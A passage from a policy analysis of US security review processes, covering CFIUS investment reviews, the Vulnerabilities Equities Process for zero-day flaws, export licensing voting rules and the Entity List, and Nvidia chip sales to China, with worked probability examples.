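Refiling makes the caseload look larger and the process look faster. A deal that was refiled within the year appears at least twice among the 207 notices, so the notices cover at most about 170 separate deals. Cases that closed during an investigation took a median of 91 days, which is roughly the legal limit for one notice, so that figure can't include the time a deal spent under an earlier notice. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada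 came first when CFIUS counted each deal once. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* infers that a high percentage of the refiled deals involved investors from China.

In the other ten cases, the parties gave up the deal. Three gave it up for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, either CFIUS could find no adequate safeguard or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. Including the two prohibitions, nine deals failed on security grounds. That is about 5% of 170 deals, compared with the 1% of notices that ended in a prohibition. The 5% still leaves out investors who never made an offer because they expected a refusal. Some of their deals would have been harmless, but nobody can count these false alarms.

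A company that rejects a safeguard has decided that the deal isn't worth the safeguard's cost, a comparison CFIUS is not allowed to make. But the company considers only its own profit. Suppose a deal would earn the buyer $20 million and bring workers and customers another $100 million, and the safeguards would cost the buyer $30 million. The buyer would abandon the deal, even though it would have left the buyer, workers and customers $90 million better off in total.

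### Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel

The best-known test of whether investment reviews really exclude benefits is a much larger deal. In December 2023, Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. The United Steelworkers union and both major candidates in the 2024 presidential race opposed the deal. In March 2024, nine months before CFIUS finished its review, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should stay in American hands.

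CFIUS was concerned that Nippon Steel might reduce American steel production, but its members could not agree whether safeguards would solve the problem. A US official told the Associated Press that some agencies doubted that a Japanese purchase created a security risk at all. The committee referred the case to Biden in December 2024 without a consensus, and Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025. The companies sued, alleging that Biden had acted for political reasons.

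Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the deal in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. The government received a "golden share" that lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, transferring jobs abroad or closing plants before agreed dates.

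One explanation is that the agreement solved the security problem. Congress told CFIUS to consider whether American industry has the capacity and workforce to meet defense needs, so investment in steel mills can count as a safeguard as well as an economic benefit. That could justify the promised investment and the limits on closing plants, but it's hard to see how the company's name affects national defense. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration threatened to use the golden share, according to the Wall Street Journal. The plan would have affected about 800 workers. The government could argue that it was protecting steel capacity, but concern for the jobs alone would also explain the threat.

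The buyer, the target and the law were the same in January and June, but the President and what Nippon Steel was offering had changed. Much of the offer was economic. This is strong evidence that benefits affected the outcome, though at the President's level, since the committee had not reached a decision in December.

### Faster treatment for favored investors

Benefits also influence how closely CFIUS looks at a deal. Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 calls for more investment from allies and closer scrutiny of investors who may pose a greater threat. It also favors safeguards that companies can complete within a set time over "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations" (quoted by A&O Shearman). To carry out the policy, the Treasury launched a Known Investor pilot program the same year, in which investors provide detailed information about themselves before they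 propose a deal. The program aims to create a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries.

This doesn't alter the legal test. An investor with a long record of cooperation may pose less of a threat, so a shorter review can be justified on security grounds alone. But the stated purpose is to attract capital, and a delay can end a deal. The committee therefore counts a benefit when it decides how to use its time, even if it doesn't do so when deciding the case.

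A hostile government that could not pass an ordinary review might also exploit the fast track by putting its money into a fund that CFIUS already trusts. The program's value therefore depends on whether officials keep checking who backs a known investor after admitting it.

### The case for leaving the weighing to elected leaders

Supporters of the CFIUS design can argue that the President should be the one to weigh benefits. The President may block a dangerous deal but doesn't have to, and so can accept some risk for the sake of jobs or an alliance. The decision is public, so voters can judge it. CFIUS deliberates in secret, and if its officials could count economic gains, a buyer might win approval for a dangerous deal by promising a bigger factory. Having the committee consider only security also gives the President a security assessment that the agencies haven't already adjusted for economic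 gains.

This is a good defense of a President who allows a risky deal, but it doesn't justify blocking a safe one. By law, the President may block a deal only on national security grounds, but courts may not review the President's findings, so a President who wanted to please a union could block a deal and call it a security risk. The defense also covers very few cases, because a deal seldom reaches the President. When it doesn't, only the parties compare the deal's benefits with the cost of the committee's terms.

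Economic interests can still enter the committee's deliberations under the rule. The committee's economic members, such as the Commerce Department, can argue that the evidence of a risk isn't credible or that a cheap safeguard would be enough. An official who wants a deal approved for its benefits has a strong incentive to argue this way.

### A process that weighs both sides

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to break into foreign computers. But if the agency keeps quiet, the flaw remains in software used by American hospitals, banks and government offices, where someone else may find it.

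The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the charter for these decisions, favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants secrecy. An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from the Departments of Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the CIA. Software companies and their customers have no seats. The National Security Agency (NSA), which uses such flaws for spying, is part of the Defense Department's delegation and runs the secretariat.

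An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. The agencies then have seven business days to discuss any objection. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't, although the charter sets no threshold for the vote. An agency that loses has five business days to appeal through the National Security Council, and the government delays any disclosure until the appeal is over. If the board restricts a flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

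The board's criteria fall into four groups:

- **Defense:** how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely it is that an attacker will find the flaw, and how many users would install a patch.
- **Intelligence and operations:** what the flaw is worth against important targets, and whether the agency could get the same information another way.
- **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.
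- **International relations:** how other countries would react.

The board also has to consider the dangers of disclosure, because attackers can study a patch to discover the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. It can also choose a middle course, such as secretly warning allied governments or telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

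The charter calls for objective and repeatable methods "to the extent possible and practical", but it assigns no weights to the criteria, so two members could agree on how a flaw rates on every criterion and still vote differently. A classified annex also exempts certain categories of flaws connected with sensitive operations and agreements with partners, so the board may never see some of the flaws that agencies most want to keep.

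### The published record

For years the government published no count of these decisions. The first count, in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, shows that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The reconsiderations are modest evidence that the yearly reviews have some effect.

People outside the government can't calculate what share of flaws the agencies disclose, because the U.S. Code requires the number submitted to be reported to Congress in classified form. The number excluded from review is also classified, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 with moderate confidence that the NSA held only dozens of such flaws (Fortune,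 2016). Most of his audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds.

ODNI also says it is unknown how many disclosed flaws have been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect this information. Yet under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw should follow up so that the board can judge whether the vendor's response was adequate. Disclosing a flaw doesn't make it safer unless someone fixes it, so without knowing how many are fixed, the board can't check whether its estimates of the benefits of disclosure are realistic.

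### How often others find the same flaw

The expected value of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely an adversary is to find it too. Suppose a year of spying with the flaw is worth 10 units to the government, and an adversary who found it in that time would do 100 units of damage. If everyone would install a patch, disclosure prevents an expected loss of 100r, where r is the chance that an adversary finds the flaw within the year. The government should disclose the flaw if r is above 10%.

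Two studies from 2017 estimated yearly rediscovery rates that fall on different sides of that line. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of zero-day flaws, which a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that after a year, outsiders would have found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. In the example, a board would keep the flaw if it used RAND's rate for r and disclose it if it used the higher rates.

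RAND's exploits came from professionals who had chosen flaws worth exploiting, so they probably resemble a government stockpile more closely than Herr and colleagues' sample does. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that researchers had reported, often for a reward, in some of the most closely examined software in the world. Many of these were probably easier to find than the flaws the NSA keeps. Both studies leave out discoveries that stayed secret, as a foreign spy agency's would, and Herr and colleagues' data include discoveries by researchers who helped to fix the flaw by reporting it. Neither rate is therefore a direct estimate of r. If the NSA held 50 flaws, others would find about three of them a year at RAND's rate and eight to ten at Herr and colleagues' rates.

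An adversary can also steal a flaw. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, including one that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that still lacked the patch. The case suggests that r should include the chance of theft, which neither study measured. It also shows that releasing a patch prevents only part of the damage. If only half of the affected systems get the patch in time, disclosure prevents half as much damage, and the break-even chance in the example rises from 10% to 20%.

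| Chance that an adversary finds the flaw in a year | Expected loss prevented if everyone installs the patch | Expected loss prevented if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 |

Secrecy is worth 10 in this example, so if the chance of rediscovery is 15%, the government should disclose the flaw if everyone will install the patch and keep it secret if only half will. The number of patched flaws, which the intelligence agencies don't collect, can matter as much as the rediscovery rate that researchers have argued about.

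### What AI does to the estimate

Both studies describe a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. AI systems now do much of this work, and anyone can run them. Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that large language models are as good as almost any security researcher. He used to consider confidential reports precious because they gave maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learned of it, but attackers can now use their own models to find flaws. The hard part for both maintainers and attackers is working out which of the many possible flaws are real.

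If Valsorda is right, r is higher than either study suggests, at least for flaws that current models can find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws, which broadly supports his view. An article abstract posted on Schneier on Security, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), describes flaw-finding AI tools in both the United States and China. Healey has now joined Michael Daniel, who oversaw the equities process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, in calling for changes to it because of the large number of flaws they expect AI to find (Healey and Daniel, *After the Flood*, 2026).

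Figures on exploitation are less alarming. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. So attackers don't seem to favor the flaws that AI finds. But the 1.3% is the share of published flaws that attackers exploit, and r is the chance that they find an unpublished one, so r can rise sharply even if that share stays the same.

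AI probably also makes each secret flaw less valuable to the government. An agency that can find a replacement in a week loses little by disclosing the flaw it has. The board's criteria include whether the agency has alternatives. A higher r and a lower value to the government both favor disclosure.

The main counterargument is that disclosure may protect people less than it used to. If a product contains hundreds of flaws that an adversary's model can find, fixing one of them hardly slows the adversary down. Maintainers also have limited time, so a flaw reported by the government may wait a long time for a patch. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through its Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalog of flaws. In the example, an r of 40% would still justify disclosure if half of the affected systems got the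 patch in time. If only a fifth did, disclosure would prevent an expected loss of just 8, which is too little to justify it.

The queue also exposes a gap in the 2017 charter. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, and publicly known flaws don't have to enter the process. An agency that learned of a flaw already reported to its maintainer could therefore exploit it until the patch arrived, without a vote by the board. This mattered less when vendors received few reports and could fix the flaws quickly.

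The board's yearly reconsideration of restricted flaws may also be too slow. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-day flaws, has long given vendors 90 days before it publishes its findings. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Under the charter's schedule, a flaw that the board restricts in January 2028 might not be reconsidered until January 2029, so an estimate of r that was right when the board voted could be badly out of date for most of the year.

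## Who decides when agencies disagree: export licensing

Export licensing has a longer procedure for settling disagreements than CFIUS or the Equities Review Board, with three interagency bodies between the licensing staff and the President. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can object. Whether an objection stops the sale depends on who decides at each level and on whether the objecting department appeals in time.

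### From a recommendation to the President

President Clinton created the current procedure in 1995 with Executive Order 12981. The regulations in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* follow it closely. BIS has nine days to check an application and decide whether to refer it to the other departments. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approving the license, with or without conditions, or denying it.

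The burden of proof falls on departments that object to a license. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and the regulation that support them, while one that recommends approval doesn't have to. If a department stays silent for 30 days, or objects without the required citations, BIS treats it as having no objection.

If the recommendations conflict, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair is a Commerce civil servant, and Commerce has a separate representative on the committee. The chair considers the four departments' recommendations and anything the applicant presents in person, then decides alone.

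A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are assistant secretaries or officials of similar rank. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal, and the committee decides by majority vote. A department that loses can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the heads of the four departments also decide by majority vote. The head of the appealing department must sign this second appeal. A department that loses there can appeal to the President.

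| Level | How it decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS staff | Approve, deny or refer | 9 days | 9 |
| Defense, State and Energy | Separate recommendations | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Chair alone | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
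| President | President alone | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The order requires the government to settle every application or refer it to the President within 90 days, and the time limits for the steps add up to exactly that. But an application can take longer, because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends checking a foreign buyer, waiting for another government's assurances or negotiating with the applicant. A department that loses before the Operating Committee can also delay a license by up to 37 more days, even if it never wins a vote.

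Commerce chairs all three bodies, but its chair has only one vote on the upper two. Under the order, the Review Board must consider the domestic economy as well as national security and foreign policy, so its members can weigh the benefits of a sale, which CFIUS can't do.

The order originally gave five agencies a vote. One of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999, leaving four voters and making ties possible. According to Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, the chair's decision stands if the Advisory Committee ties. A department that wants to reverse the chair therefore needs three of the four votes. If Commerce supports the chair, Defense can reverse the decision only by persuading both State and Energy.

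### How often the chair overrules a department

Kim describes and defends the process in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, a 2021 Bass, Berry & Sims article. Departments have traditionally escalated about 1% of license applications to the Operating Committee, and they appeal 5% to 10% of its decisions. Cases rarely reach the Review Board. BIS was processing nearly 40,000 applications a year by 2024, so at those rates about 400 would reach the Operating Committee and 20 to 40 would go on to the Advisory Committee.

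Kim compares the chair to a neutral judge who applies the regulations to the facts. In Kim's view, a department that thinks the regulations are too loose should try to change them rather than use a single application to make new policy. Giving the decision to a civil servant also keeps politics out of it and stops any one department from dominating.

Kim denies that the committee routinely ignores Defense. In the vast majority of recent cases, the chair's decision followed a unanimous recommendation. Since only disputed applications reach the committee, the departments must often have come to agree while discussing them. When the chair did go against Defense, Kim says, either the facts didn't support its recommendation or the regulations didn't allow a denial. That may be right, but Kim made those judgments, and outsiders can't check them because the discussions are confidential.

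Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reached a much harsher conclusion after a 90-day review of BIS. The committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) describes "a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology" to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. According to the trade journal AJOT, McCaul's report recommended replacing BIS's final say with a majority vote and criticized the five-day deadline for appeals.

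The review's main figure, as reported in Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*, is a 60% rise in the Operating Committee's non-consensus decisions over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, since the rise could be from 10 to 16 or from 200 to 320. In a House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Representative Richard McCormick took it to mean that the chair had ignored everyone else's objections "60 percent of the time", which doesn't follow from a 60% rise. Harder cases may also explain some of the increase. In 2019, the government began requiring licenses to sell lower-level technology to the Chinese company Huawei, and Kim says the rules didn't make clear which of those sales to approve.

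McCormick said that in more than 10% of decisions, the chair appeared to take a position that only one other member of the committee supported. If that member represented the only one of the four departments that agreed with the chair, a majority vote would have gone against the chair. But McCormick may have been counting the chair as Commerce's vote, in which case the departments were split two to two and a vote would have tied.

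He also said that BIS had denied less than 2% of licenses in a six-month period while approving $100 billion worth for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. These figures may reflect a lenient policy, but they don't show that the chair overruled anyone, since Defense may have agreed to many of the approvals or failed to object in time.

Kim's low appeal rate doesn't settle the matter either. The departments may accept 90% to 95% of the chair's decisions because they find them reasonable, or because an appeal takes a senior official's signature, a legal argument and a quick decision about whether to pursue it. A department might also let a bad decision stand to save its influence for a worse one. A record of how the Advisory Committee voted on the appeals it heard would help to distinguish these explanations. If the committee reversed the chair in half of them, the unappealed decisions would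 deserve more suspicion.

### Proposals to replace the chair with a vote

For some goods, the Operating Committee is already supposed to vote. Clinton's *Executive Order 13020* (Federal Register, 1996) required a majority vote for certain commercial communication satellites and the technology for the hottest parts of aircraft engines. A 2018 law added "emerging or foundational technology" to these categories, but under the U.S. Code such matters "may be decided by majority vote", which allows the chair to decide without a vote. McCormick complained in 2024 that the chair typically did so.

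The House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026), which McCormick introduced in March, would change "may" to "shall" and extend majority voting to all disputed licenses for Russia and for countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China. An earlier version passed the House in March 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 6602*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the 2026 version 44 to 0 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Export Dispute Resolution Act*, and in June McCormick offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill.

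The change would be smaller than its supporters suggest. If the committee can't reach a majority, the chair still decides, so Commerce would keep its advantage in every two-to-two split. Departments can already get a majority vote by appealing to the Advisory Committee. The bill would mainly help a department that has three votes but doesn't want to use a senior official's time on an appeal. It could also lead to approvals that the chair would have refused.

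Representative Susan Wild supported the 2024 bill because she thought it would speed up decisions. She said that any of the four departments could already block a decision by escalating it, and she expected the bill to lead to fewer escalations.

Under the Department of Commerce's *Interagency Committee Consultation on Export Controls* (1971), a single objection to the Operating Committee chair's recommendation normally sent the matter up to the Advisory Committee automatically. Today the chair's decision stands unless the objector acts within five days.

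### How a voting rule trades one error for the other

The choice between a veto, a majority and a single decision-maker determines how many false alarms and missed threats the process produces, even if every department's judgment stays the same. Suppose each of the four departments objects to a harmless license with a chance of 0.1 and to a harmful one with a chance of 0.6, and that they make their errors independently. If one objection is enough to block a license, the chance of blocking a harmless one is

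1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

and the chance of blocking a harmful one is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. If it takes at least three objections, the chance for a harmless license is

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.4%

and the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 gives 48% for a harmful one. The single veto misses very few threats but stops a third of harmless trade. The three-of-four rule almost never stops a harmless sale but lets through more than half of the harmful ones.

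The best rule depends on how common harmful applications are. In the software example, a false alarm costs 100 and a missed threat costs 5,000. If the same values apply here and 10 of 1,000 applications are harmful, a single veto blocks about 340 harmless licenses and misses 0.25 threats on average, for a total cost of about 35,300. Requiring three objections blocks only four harmless licenses but misses about five threats, for a cost of 26,600. Requiring two blocks about 52 harmless licenses and misses fewer than two threats, for the lowest cost of the three, 14,100.

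With these values, requiring two objections is the best rule as long as between 0.28% and 3.7% of applications are harmful. Above that range the single veto does better, and below it the three-of-four rule does. Part of the dispute between Kim and McCaul may therefore be about how many applications are harmful. Even if two people agree about how well each department judges, the one who thinks that one in ten sales to China helps its military should want a single veto, while the one who thinks it is one in a thousand should want to require more objections.

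A chair who always followed one department would block 10% of harmless licenses and 60% of harmful ones. Requiring two objections would do better, blocking 5% of harmless licenses and 82% of harmful ones. But Kim's description of the job suggests that a good chair does more than follow one department, since the chair can compare the reasons behind each recommendation.

### Departments that make the same mistakes

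The calculation assumes that the departments err independently, but they probably don't. They may all rely on the same intelligence report, or on the same documents from a buyer who has disguised the real customer. An adversary who adapts to the review process also has a strong incentive to prepare an application that looks harmless to all four.

Suppose the departments share their information so completely in half of all cases that they all reach the same view, right or wrong, and in the other half they judge independently. Each department is just as accurate as before.

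| Objections needed to block | Harmless blocked, independent | Harmful blocked, independent | Harmless blocked, half shared | Harmful blocked, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 97% | 22% | 79% |
| Two | 5.2% | 82% | 7.6% | 71% |
| Three | 0.4% | 48% | 5.2% | 54% |
| Four | 0.01% | 13% | 5.0% | 36% |

Shared errors make the rules' results more similar. The single veto now misses 21% of harmful licenses instead of 3%, and the three-of-four rule blocks about fourteen times as many harmless licenses as before. If the departments always agreed, every rule would block 10% of harmless licenses and 60% of harmful ones. A government in that position would gain more from an independent source of information about buyers than from changing how the committee votes.

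The departments can also differ too much for a vote to work well. Kim says that Energy looks mainly at whether an item could help a nuclear weapons program, while Defense looks at military uses. Suppose a harmful item has a nuclear use that only Energy is likely to recognize, so Energy has a 90% chance of objecting and the other three departments have a 10% chance each. If any department can veto, the item is blocked 93% of the time. Under the three-of-four rule it is blocked only 2.5% of the time, because the three departments that don't understand the danger outvote the one that does. A chair who listened to Energy's reasons could block the item without every department having a veto. This is a better argument for the present system than neutrality, but it depends on the chair being able to tell an expert's warning from a routine objection.

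Changing the rule would also change how departments behave. An official with a veto might use it whenever a sale looked slightly doubtful, and an official who expected to lose every vote might stop studying the applications. The chances of 0.1 and 0.6 would then change too.

### A list that is easier to join than to leave

The same departments use different rules for the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organizations that can't receive specified American goods without a license. The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, decides who goes on it. The other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which reproduces the regulation, shows that adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous one.

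With four independent members and the same accuracy as before, the committee would vote to list a harmless company only 0.4% of the time and a dangerous one 48% of the time. Any one member can block a listed company's removal, so a request for removal would fail 34% of the time for a harmless company and 97% of the time for a dangerous one. Requiring broad agreement to list a company and unanimity to remove it makes sense if new evidence usually makes a company look worse. It makes less sense if the original decision was a mistake, because the company then needs every member to admit it.

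If a vote on a listing is tied or otherwise lacks a majority by the deadline, the matter goes up to the Advisory Committee, and from there it can go to the Review Board and the President. When Treasury takes part as a fifth member, three votes are still enough to list a company, so the chance of listing a dangerous one rises from 48% to 68%.

Any member can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Practice can depart far from this rule, as a recent dispute shows. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that officials had pressed Commerce since at least May to act against companies suspected of diverting to China chips made by Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. One was the Singapore company Megaspeed. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary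 of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer took the matter to President Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that restrictions would start a trade war, and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump approved action, as he had in May and August. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the other claims.

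Treasury, Defense and State would make up a majority of the five-member committee, so in principle they could have listed Megaspeed months earlier over Commerce's objection. Caputo and Curi describe arguments among cabinet members but mention no such vote. One possible reason is that BIS drafts the changes to the list, so even a majority depends on Commerce to carry out its decision.

The listing appeared on November 23, 18 days after the meeting with Trump. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), it covers Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. It includes no allegation that any diversion took place. BIS will now review applications for licenses to sell to these companies under a presumption of denial, so the seller must show why a license should be granted.

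### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The most important recent decisions on chips for China show how little the committees matter once the President has taken a position. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a license for it, which halted sales. The administration reversed course three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

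On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the government's share rose to 25%. BIS changed its rules afterward. It had in effect presumed that it would deny licenses for such sales, but on January 13, 2026, it began to consider them case by case, provided that the sales met certain security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

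Huang argued that selling China less advanced chips would keep it dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. This is a version of the claim that a buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere, or soon will. Critics focused on what China could do with the chips. In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House select committee on China, warned of "potentially millions of chips" that were generations beyond what China could make. He also asked for "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision", which suggests that Congress hadn't seen any. Representative Brian Mast, who had succeeded McCaul as committee chairman, said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy such chips freely (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 that month for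 a bill to require licenses for certain chip exports (Roll Call, 2026).

The dispute was also about the government's share of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which the United States had previously refused to do. A revenue share gives the government a reason to approve a sale without making the chips any safer. If the government received 25 of the 100 in benefit in the software example, approval would have a positive expected value for it whenever the chance of harm was below about 0.5% (25 divided by 5,025).

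Trump's announcement settled the general policy, but BIS still had to rule on each application. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records that Mast released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Some of the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused. Alibaba and Tencent each received approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, although the Pentagon had designated both as Chinese military companies.

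Other departments did object to some of the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The executive order allows Commerce to win such a dispute, but the Operating Committee's chair is supposed to decide after hearing both sides. If Kessler's instructions reached the chair, they would undermine the chair's independence, which Kim's defense of the process depends on.

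Defense, State and Energy could have appealed and outvoted Commerce three to one. The deliberations are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they tried. They had two reasons not to. The January rule had removed the presumption of denial, their easiest legal ground for an objection, so they would have needed evidence against a particular buyer or sale. And Commerce could have appealed any defeat to Trump, who had already announced that he wanted the sales to go ahead, so the departments had little reason to fight for a decision they could expect him to reverse.

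China's own policy was the main limit on sales. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He used the small number to play down the danger, while FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argued that even limited sales posed a serious risk. In August, Beijing was allowing deliveries only under case-by-case import licenses, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, chips were piling up in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

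On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped selling China licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. Washington had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips, but so few arrived that the sales provide hardly any evidence about whether Kessler or his critics judged the danger correctly.

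## The argument that others will supply it anyway

Jensen Huang's case for selling Nvidia's chips to China rested partly on the claim that China would otherwise find or build a replacement. Sellers of restricted goods have long argued this way, and AI companies now apply the same reasoning to their own models. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The adversary can get an equivalent from someone else.
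2. Refusal therefore prevents little harm.
3. Refusal costs the seller money and may weaken an industry that national security depends on.
4. So the sale or release should go ahead.

People who make this argument can accept nearly everything security officials say about the danger. Even if the buyer is hostile and the item is deadly, they say, refusing the sale is pointless if the buyer can order it elsewhere.

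### How good the substitute has to be

Suppose a sale is worth 100, and there is a 10% chance that the buyer will use the item to cause a loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 500, so an official who ignores substitutes refuses. If s is the chance that the buyer would get an equivalent anyway, refusal prevents an expected loss of only

5,000 × 0.1 × (1 − s)

If s is 90%, refusal prevents 50, which is less than the sale is worth, so the official should approve. If s is 70%, refusal prevents 150, and the official should refuse. The break-even point is 80%, so "they can probably get it elsewhere" isn't enough to justify this sale.

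Strict worst-case reasoning gives an official little basis for rejecting the argument. If the buyer might find another supplier, even if that is very unlikely, the worst outcome of refusing is also a loss of 5,000, and maximin no longer favors refusal. An official who still wants to refuse has to say how unlikely another supplier is, which means using probabilities.

An equivalent also has to match in quality, quantity and timing. A foreign factory that can make 20,000 chips can't fill an order for 100,000. A substitute that arrives in three years gives the defender three years to prepare, though how much that helps depends on how the defender uses the time. A buyer who could get the same thing elsewhere but still wants the American version must see some advantage in it, perhaps only a lower price, and refusing the sale denies the buyer that advantage.

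The decision can also change s. Approving a sale may keep a foreign competitor small by taking its customers, as Huang argued, while refusing it may guarantee that competitor the market it needs to catch up. Approval may also prompt other governments to approve their own companies' sales. A seller who assumes the substitute will exist regardless of the decision makes the same mistake as a defender who treats the chance of attack as fixed.

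The premise about industry is disputed too. The Congressional Research Service (2009) describes one camp that believes lost market share and jobs can themselves damage American security, and another that believes security concerns must come first. The first camp needs evidence that the lost sales are large enough to affect what the industry can supply to the military, not only that they reduce profit.

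### Foreign availability in export law

The first premise is called foreign availability in export law. Under BIS regulations, an item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a source outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective. An item is available in fact if the country produces it or can obtain it from a third country. A forecast that China will make an equivalent chip in a few years would be hard to fit into that definition.

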